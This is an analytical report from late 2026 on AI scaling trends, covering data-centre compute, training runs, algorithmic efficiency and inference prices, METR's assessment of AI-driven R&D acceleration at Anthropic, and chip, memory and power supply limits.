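The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The table shows some of the record-holders. The latest figure for Colossus 2 comes from *Trends in AI*, which Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
| Sept 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
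| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| Mar 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| By Nov 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.5 million |
| Jan 2028 (planned) | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million |

Epoch AI fitted the seven-month trend to only ten records, and it estimates most sites' capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements. When it randomly varied the sizes and dates to reflect this uncertainty, most of the resulting doubling times fell between 5 and 10 months.

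Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so a check of the record next September would show almost no growth for nearly a year. It then expects two very large sites, QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta Hyperion, to bring the record back to its trend around the end of 2027. If Hyperion reaches 3.7 million on schedule, the record will have doubled every 7.4 months between August 2024 and January 2028, despite the pause. Epoch AI considers delays more likely than early completion.

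The largest data centre sets only a loose limit on the largest training run. Several companies may share a site, and one company can join several sites into a single cluster, though Epoch AI says this is still uncommon.

### The largest training runs

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, or doubling times of 4.6 to 6 months. In June 2024, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* reported that training compute for notable AI models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024. The two estimates cover different sets of models, but they give no reason to think that growth has sped up.

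Training compute has grown faster than chip sales because companies have used more chips for each run and trained for longer. Neither trend can continue indefinitely. If training compute grows fivefold a year while the world's computing capacity grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of that capacity doubles every year.

Little is known about the runs of 2026, because leading developers rarely publish their training compute. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4, from summer 2025, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. If the trend had continued, the largest run would now be around 5×10²⁷ FLOP. A rough calculation shows what that would take:

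training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

Running at 40% of peak for 100 days, 1.5 million H100-equivalents at 990 trillion FLOP/s each would perform 5.1×10²⁷ FLOP. Colossus 2 is therefore just about large enough to keep up with the trend, provided one developer has the whole site for those 100 days. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic as users of the site, which makes exclusive use by one developer less likely.

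Growth in training compute may have paused. Anson Ho writes in Epoch AI's 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Few developers publish figures, so an apparent lack of growth could mean either that training runs stopped getting larger or that nobody outside the companies knows how large they were.

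The rapid rise in spending on reinforcement learning may also be hard to sustain. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep up that rate of growth for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their infrastructure. If they were right, this source of growth should be slowing by early 2027.

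### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend on compute

Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI, which means they double every 6 and 7.6 months respectively. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* says OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending.

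Spending growth is only a rough guide to growth in capacity, because a dollar buys more computing power when chips improve and less when rental prices rise.

Both companies' computing capacity can grow faster than the world's supply of chips for a while, because most AI computing power belongs to others. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind, which was probably close behind OpenAI, used between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 5% to 12% of the 20.2 million that chipmakers had sold by then.

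Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that this catching-up has to end. If a group of developers uses 25% of the world's computing power, and its use grows fourfold a year while the world total grows 2.5-fold, its share would be 40% after one year and 64% after two. In the third year it would need slightly more than all the computing power in the world. After that, the group's use could grow only as fast as the total, so its doubling time would lengthen from 6 months to 9 even if chip production never slowed.

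### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Researchers usually use published models to estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, and they do so in one of two ways.

The simpler way to measure efficiency growth is to choose a level of capability and track the compute needed to reach it. If the first model at that level took 10²⁵ FLOP and another developer matched it a year later with 2×10²⁴, efficiency grew fivefold in that year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this by grouping models with similar capability scores, then keeping only those that used less compute than any earlier model in the group.

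This leaves very few models at each level, so chance differences in release dates can produce absurd estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain to a year gives an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times.

The other way is to fit a statistical model to all the data at once. In its simplest form, it looks like this:

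capability = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(training compute) + *c* × (year)

Here *b* is the gain from using ten times the compute, and *c* is the yearly gain with compute held constant. If *b* is 10 points and *c* is 5, a year of better methods adds half as many points as a tenfold increase in compute. On a logarithmic scale, that is equivalent to multiplying compute by √10, or about 3.2.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 measurements of how well models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, equivalent to a 2.8-fold efficiency gain a year. Epoch AI's summary of the work gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The conference version gives a much wider 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, equivalent to gains of between 64-fold and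 1.5-fold a year.

Even the wider interval may be too narrow. The statistical model assumes that every developer had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Ho, the study's lead author, reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that correcting this assumption could make the estimated growth rate much higher or as much as nine times lower. The study also covers only pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning used to train recent reasoning models.

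### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tests whether a better algorithm cuts the compute needed for small and large models by the same factor, as most estimates assume. It reports training experiments that compare the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced.

A modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP of training compute and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶ FLOP. The advantage therefore grew about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

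The team then estimated how much efficiency had improved for the largest models of 2023, and found a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Most of it came from two changes:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer | about 350× |
| Training smaller models on more data for the same compute | 3.7× |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6× |

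The three factors multiply to give the total. An earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues implied a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency over about a decade. Gundlach and colleagues put the improvement at perhaps only 20-fold for a tiny model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP. Moore's law would have given a 32-fold improvement over ten years, so hardware may have improved faster than algorithms for small models.

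These results suggest that much of the measured progress came from a few old ideas becoming more valuable as developers bought more compute. But the evidence depends on a very long extrapolation. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, while the largest models of 2023 used far more. The advantage might well stop growing between those scales. The team also relied on other studies for its estimate of the effect of better data, and did not cover reinforcement learning.

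### Recent estimates disagree more than older ones

In December 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimated that algorithmic efficiency had improved 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models released from 2023 to 2025. The estimate includes later stages of training as well as pre-training. A commenter on the version posted for discussion thought these figures were too high but that 3-fold a year was too low.

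"Catch-up" means matching a capability that another model already has, which can be much easier than reaching it first. One way is distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. This apparent gain of more than 30-fold is possible only after somebody has trained the larger model.

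Ho's own best guess in 2026 was that efficiency grew about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, counting all stages of training. Ho doubts that new algorithms alone explain this. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be almost a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier, yet their designs are not very different. Ho suspects that better training data explains much of the gain. Developers have moved from raw web pages to text that they filter heavily or generate with other models, and they now spend billions of dollars on data.

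At the low end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimated a gain of about 1.6-fold a year when both the data and the size of the model stay the same. The table sets these estimates side by side:

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Time for the required compute to halve | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 18 months | Fixed data and model size |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.2× | 10 months | Models trained with 10²³ FLOP |
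| Ho and colleagues | 2.8× | 8 months | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Ho's 2026 guess | 10× | 3.6 months | All stages of training |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | 2 to 3 months | Catching up, 2023–2025 |

The tenfold figure covers more kinds of improvement than the 2.8-fold figure, so the difference between them does not show that progress accelerated. Ho thinks progress may have sped up as developers put more effort into the later stages of training, but there is too little public data to check. A proper test would apply one method to the same kind of model in both periods.

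Estimates can also agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, examines three estimates that all imply halving times of 6 to 8 months. One is the result from Ho and colleagues, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one comes from the prices companies charge for running models. Training a model and running one are different activities, so similar figures for the two don't confirm each other.

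### Why falling prices are an imperfect measure

Prices are easier to track than training compute because companies publish them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year for frontier models, or 33% to 44% a quarter. To estimate the part due to better algorithms, the study included only open models, which many companies can host, because competition should limit changes in profit margins. It then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year.

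How fast inference prices fall depends heavily on the chosen level of performance. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* reported falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year across six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls were in the latest year of data, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

Competition can change prices without any technical progress. In summer 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. A measure of efficiency based on price would count this as a fivefold gain for the same model. The price alone can't show whether OpenAI found a cheaper way to run it.

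The measured fall in AI prices depends heavily on the method. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) compares two methods for January 2025 to July 2026. Following the same models over time gives a fall of only about 7% a year, because companies seldom cut a model's price by much after launch. Tracking all the models on sale and adjusting for their quality gives a fall of roughly 40% a year. Most of that fall came in steps, when new models offered more capability at a similar price. A price series can therefore be nearly flat for months even if the long-term trend has not slowed.

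Even 40% a year is far slower than the 5-fold to 10-fold falls in *The Price of Progress*. This is probably because the index reflects typical prices across the market, while the larger figures follow the cheapest way to reach a particular score. The index also tracks the price of a token, while *The Price of Progress* tracks the price of running a benchmark, which depends on how many tokens a model writes as well. The two studies cover different periods too, so the gap is not good evidence that price falls have slowed.

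### Combining compute and algorithms

Researchers often combine the two sources of growth in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

It measures how much compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with older methods. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency 2.8-fold, effective compute grows 14-fold a year and doubles every 3.1 months. The estimate is very sensitive to the efficiency figure:

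| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 8× | 4.0 months |
| 2.8× | 14× | 3.1 months |
| 10× | 50× | 2.1 months |

Multiplying the rates this way is valid only if they are independent and describe the same models. The tenfold estimate probably includes some distillation, which helps developers copy existing capabilities more than it helps them reach new ones. If it does, multiplying it by the growth of the largest training runs would overstate progress at the frontier.

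The growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency are also linked if some algorithms work better at larger scale. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps growing 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, and nobody invents a better algorithm. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the advantage nearly doubles each year, so effective compute grows 9.8-fold a year and doubles every 3.6 months. An analyst might credit the efficiency gain to new research, although it came entirely from larger training runs.

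If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the recent pace of chip sales, the Transformer's advantage would grow only about 1.5-fold a year, and effective compute would double every 6.4 months. If efficiency were instead independent of compute and still doubled each year, the doubling time would be 5.2 months. The exact figures are not a forecast, because they rely on extending small experiments to models billions of times larger. But if the link between efficiency and compute holds even partly, a slowdown in training compute would also reduce the measured gains from algorithms.

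## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Developers use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next generation, so each improvement in AI could help speed up the next one. The best evidence that this has begun comes from Anthropic, whose models have improved on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Estimates of how much of that speed-up AI caused range from under half to about 80%. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because Anthropic has kept much of the evidence private.

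### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tracks its models with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes internal benchmarks as well as public ones. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. In April 2026 Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier AECI trend. Anthropic estimated how much the trend had steepened by placing a breakpoint at each of two earlier models:

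| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

A single high score can produce both ratios. Suppose Mythos Preview was 8 points above the old trend and Opus 4.6 was exactly on it. A line that bends at Opus 4.6 must rise the extra 8 points in 61 days, which adds about 48 points a year to the slope. A line that bends at Opus 4.5 has 134 days to rise and must also fit Opus 4.6's on-trend score, so the best fit adds only about 17 points a year. The new slopes would be about 63 and 32 points a year, not far from Anthropic's figures. A one-off jump therefore looks more like a much faster trend when the break is closer to the last model.

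Mythos Preview looked ahead of trend when compared with earlier Anthropic models, but not when compared with the best models from any developer. Todd reported that outside analysts put it at about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, roughly on trend for the industry. A reader pointed out that the analysts had converted this score from Anthropic's own data, so the two charts agreed about Mythos Preview and differed in the models they compared it with. That score may have been slightly high, because Anthropic had assigned the reference score of 130 to a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Epoch AI had.

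Chance, one of Todd's four explanations, was plausible because there was only one measurement, and because Anthropic had been behind on Epoch AI's index and might just have caught up. Mythos Preview's price was about five times that of earlier models, which suggested a much larger model and so a larger training run.

The argument from general skills is that a model that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should also be able to do so over several months. One reader objected that a junior programmer who can finish a major feature alone cannot yet lead a project that lasts years.

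Higher researcher productivity could explain the result only if Anthropic was making progress about three times as fast as before. Todd thought this unlikely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had estimated that AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, and Todd calculated that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic also attributed the advances it could identify to human research, but it did not publish the details.

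### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

By autumn there were more models to compare, and METR, an outside group, had studied Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff to the assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic for its analysis.

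Anthropic also shared benchmark scores for unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to test those models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 times or three times. On the AECI, the main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

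The unreleased models were important to this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at the old pace. The newer internal models kept improving faster than the old pace, which made a lasting change in slope more plausible.

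### What the estimate of 1.9 depends on

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices matter at least as much:

| Analysis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate | about 1.7 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos Preview | 1.6 to 1.7 |

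The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes partly from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. According to Brinsa, most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. This is the same problem as the ECI's arbitrary scale.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The main analysis may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent speed-up look too large. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the first explanation is right, 1.4 is the better estimate of Anthropic's speed-up.

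The last row of the table allows for both a jump and a steeper slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a reader of METR's assessment, used Claude to redraw its chart in several ways. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to learn to use the model, raised the ratio to 1.69. dprkay also warns that the scores are uncertain enough that the apparent bend could be noise.

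Anthropic's slow start could also exaggerate its speedup. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up about twofold once, rather than the whole industry doing so twice. Anthropic's speedup might then be a late benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning, which had helped OpenAI earlier, and could have happened even if AI systems did not help with the research.

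This explanation fits both the lower figure for all developers and METR's view that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It explains the start of the faster trend better than it explains any further steepening in 2026. If Anthropic's models keep improving faster than OpenAI's did after 2024, a delayed version of the same change will become a less convincing explanation.

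After checking Anthropic's internal compute data, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's speed-up. Compute that grows by the same factor every year should add roughly the same number of index points every year, so it would steepen the line only if its growth accelerated. METR's conclusion is about the trend and, as dprkay suggests, may not rule out that one unusually large training run caused a jump at Mythos Preview.

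The time-horizon data do not clearly show a second doubling of pace. When the ECI launched, five points were roughly equivalent to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If the same were true of the AECI, growth of 15.5 points a year would mean a doubling every 3.9 months, and growth of 29 points would mean one every 2.1 months. METR's November update gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is much closer to the slower pace. That figure covers several developers and probably averages over a longer period, so it doesn't rule out a recent speed-up at Anthropic, but it is a reason not to apply METR's finding to the whole industry.

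### From faster researchers to faster progress

Researchers' time and the compute for experiments both limit how quickly a company can improve its models. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. But if researchers write experiments twice as fast without getting more chips, they can't run twice as many at the same size. They have to delay some experiments and make others smaller and less informative, so progress speeds up by less than their work does.

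Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, shows how to calculate the effect, starting from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce. (Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.) Contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Suppose they had spent half their time coding, and AI did not speed up the other half of their work. A standard economic formula then gives:

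researchers' productivity gain = 8^0.5 = 2.8

The exponent is the share of time they spent coding. This gain is meant to equal the benefit of everyone working 2.8 times as fast at everything, including meetings and planning. Kwa found that this multiplier stays between about 2.75 and 2.91 under a wide range of assumptions about how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other work.

The next step brings in compute, using a formula from Greenblatt:

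gain in research progress = (researchers' productivity gain)^0.55 × (growth in compute for experiments)^0.45

If compute for experiments stays the same, the second term equals 1, and the gain is 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. To double the pace of research without more compute, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive.

Capability also improves through larger training runs, which faster research does not directly affect. If training compute grows fivefold a year, better methods account for about 40% of the growth in effective compute when efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, and about 60% when it improves tenfold. If methods improved 1.8 times as fast while training compute grew as before, overall progress would be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

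| Stage | Gain |
|---|---|
| Code per contributor | 8× |
| Researchers' productivity | 2.8× |
| Pace of research, with the same compute | 1.8× |
| Overall pace of capability growth | 1.3× to 1.5× |

METR's estimate of 1.9 is above that range, so either AI helped Anthropic's researchers more than this example assumes, or other causes contributed too. If AI also made researchers' work outside coding 1.3 times as fast, their productivity gain would rise from 2.8 to 3.2, and the pace of research would be 1.9 times what it was.

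Small changes in the exponents change the conclusion a lot. Todd's step from 1.6 to 1.2 implies that AI would have to make researchers roughly six times as productive to double the pace of progress. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, and the company said in April that doubling its overall pace would take a gain about ten times larger. On Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold gain would already be enough to double the pace of research. The disagreement is hard to resolve because none of these exponents comes from an experiment in which a company changed its researchers' productivity while keeping compute fixed.

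### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up in October 2026, perhaps about 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the extra progress, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without that extra help. Hiring is one possible reason for the remaining speed-up. Two of the 11 researchers whom METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them said it was probably the biggest factor.

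Compute for experiments is another possible explanation. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also give its researchers more chips for testing ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that faster researchers would give Anthropic a strong reason to do this, and that allowing for the extra chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

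The formula shows why the share can fall so far. Suppose researchers' productivity and compute for experiments both double. Productivity contributes a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, and compute contributes a factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37, which multiply to 2. Measured in doublings, researchers supply 55% of the gain. If AI caused 80% of their improvement and hiring caused the rest, AI's direct share would be 80% of 55%, or 44%.

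One could still credit AI with the whole chain of effects, since it gave the company its reason to buy the extra chips. The distinction matters for forecasts because progress that depends on more experimental compute can slow when chips become scarce, even if the models keep making researchers more productive. Tadepalli's argument also starts from Anthropic's incentives, and figures for the company's actual spending on experiments would be better evidence.

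Anthropic's estimates rose during 2026. In its August risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). It was less confident than before because its best tests were close to saturation. A private version of the report was even more equivocal. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company also considered a factor above two plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

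These estimates compare research with AI to research without any AI. METR's 1.9 comes from comparing October 2026 with an earlier period when Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI, and it includes every cause of faster progress. Because the two numbers measure different things, their closeness doesn't confirm either one.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz, so METR's findings surprised even some researchers who follow the subject closely.

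Readers can't check the 80% estimate. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. In one published quotation, an Anthropic researcher gives a favoured explanation for the speed-up, but readers can tell only that it was a factor other than AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

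METR said it was free to share its highest-level conclusions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is hard to weigh while the analysis of bottlenecks remains private. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although staff described early signs that this might change.

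### Why productivity surveys are weak evidence

Anthropic's staff have reported rapidly growing productivity gains from AI. In February, their median estimate was that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. The average estimate for Mythos Preview was about fourfold. In informal Slack polls in October, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, though METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. If the 12-fold gain were real, Greenblatt's formula implies that research would be almost four times as fast even without extra compute.

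People can misjudge even whether AI is speeding up their work or slowing it down. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Some of them were new to AI tools, and the tools have improved a lot since then, so the trial is a poor guide to the size of the effect in 2026. Kwa notes that METR later had trouble repeating this kind of trial because programmers were reluctant to work without AI.

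People surveyed by METR (2026) typically estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast. The two figures can differ because people can use AI to finish tasks that they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected the multiple to reach 2.5 in March 2027.

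METR (2026) also criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its wording and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a true fourfold gain as one where Anthropic would be equally happy to keep AI or to give it up in exchange for all its technical staff working four times as fast. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

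Counts of code avoid some of these biases but introduce others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. AI may write more lines than a person would need for the same function, and staff may ask it for programs that add little to research. If AI's code is 1.83 times as long as a person's, which is Kwa's central guess, eight times as many lines amounts to only 4.4 times as much useful code. The productivity gain then falls to about twofold, and the pace of research with the same compute rises only about 1.5-fold.

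### What models can do on research tasks

AI has improved quickly at research tasks with a clear goal. In an internal Anthropic test reported by Tom's Hardware, each new model has to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The speed-up therefore doubled about every 2.7 months, but this estimate is based on only two results, both measured by Anthropic. The test also doesn't show that a whole training run would become 52 times as fast, because developers have usually optimised their real training code already.

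In spring 2026, few of Anthropic's researchers thought AI could do a colleague's whole job. Todd describes a survey of 18 of them in which one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on its scaffold. None thought this possible for Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected that the numbers for Mythos Preview would fall after further discussion.

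AI had also helped less with deciding what to try. Kwa quotes Anthropic's statement from April that the speed-up was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". AI can still speed up research by writing code and running more experiments while people choose the ideas. The statement is too old to cover the newer internal models whose scores METR studied in the autumn.

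## Supply and money limits that could slow the trends

Even if AI makes researchers faster, developers still need chips, electricity and money. Chips are the tightest limit, because packaging, memory and advanced silicon were all scarce in 2026. Buildings with enough power come next, followed by money. The large cloud companies' capital spending overtook the cash from their operations in 2026, about when Epoch AI had expected, but they have so far borrowed the difference. The biggest developers could avoid a general shortage for several years by taking a larger share of the world's compute.

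### Packaging, memory and silicon

Advanced packaging places the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, calls its version CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies. They could get more logic dies by outbidding phone makers, but they had almost no other buyers to outbid for packaging and memory, so they had to wait for suppliers to expand.

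TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so these figures are outside estimates:

| Date | CoWoS wafers per month | Doubling time since the last |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 9 months |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 13 months |
| 2027 (reported plan) | at least 200,000 | 16 months or less |

*TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports the 2027 figure as market talk. On these figures, packaging capacity is growing more slowly than in 2024, but growth in computing power need not slow as much. Rubin does almost four times as many 8-bit operations per second as the B200 with the same number of large dies, so a packaging line that switches to Rubin could produce far more computing power from a similar number of wafers.

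Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. The shortage eased as TSMC expanded, but supply has since tightened again. TSMC's chief executive called packaging capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026 (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), and it was still short in September (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, so machines ordered now would add little capacity before the second half of 2027.

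Memory became the main bottleneck during 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), published in May, described all three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as effectively sold out and forecast that the shortage would last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three. New chips also need more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 GB, about twice as much as the H200, so if every buyer switched from the H200 to the B300, doubling the supply of HBM would not allow any more chips. The shortage limits growth but has not stopped it. By December, Nvidia was shipping at least 72,000 Rubin chips a month, which need at least 576,000 stacks of HBM.

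Logic dies are becoming a tighter limit because Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which was also short in September. TSMC expects its second Arizona factory to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027 and a new 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan to do so in the first half of 2028, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on its October earnings call. Wafers can be shifted to AI chips from phones and computers in the meantime. Starting from a 12% share, that could support about three doublings at the very most, and at rising prices.

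A packaging shortage probably takes between six months and a year to affect new models. Packaging happens about eight weeks before a chip ships. Installation has taken anywhere from a few weeks to three months, a large training run takes about three months, and the developer then has to test the model. A shortage of logic dies takes about two months longer to have an effect, because TSMC makes them about 16 weeks before shipment. The effect is gradual because developers keep the chips they already have.

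### Electric power and construction

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Computing capacity at the largest site doubled every seven months over roughly the same period. Power therefore grew 2.3-fold a year and computing capacity 3.3-fold, so computing capacity per watt rose by about 43% a year. That is close to the 40% annual improvement Epoch AI found in leading chips.

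If chips stopped getting more energy-efficient, as Nvidia's latest have in 16-bit arithmetic, computing capacity would double every ten months instead of every seven, even if companies kept adding electrical power as fast as before.

The largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. Developers need land with a large grid connection, permits, electrical equipment and a builder ready to start, and the land itself is rarely the hard part. They can get enough capacity by using several sites at once. Fluidstack, for example, is leasing 1.43 gigawatts for its partner Anthropic across five sites, none larger than 430 megawatts. The record for the largest single site could therefore stop rising for a time while every developer keeps growing.

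Chip sales can stay high during a shortage of powered buildings, because companies may buy chips before they have anywhere to run them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) illustrates how large the gap between chips sold and chips running could be. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to install, and about 12 million if they take six. Lengthening the delay from three months to six would therefore cut running capacity by about 25% without any fall in sales. If the extra delay stayed fixed, this loss would happen only once, as with government reviews of new models.

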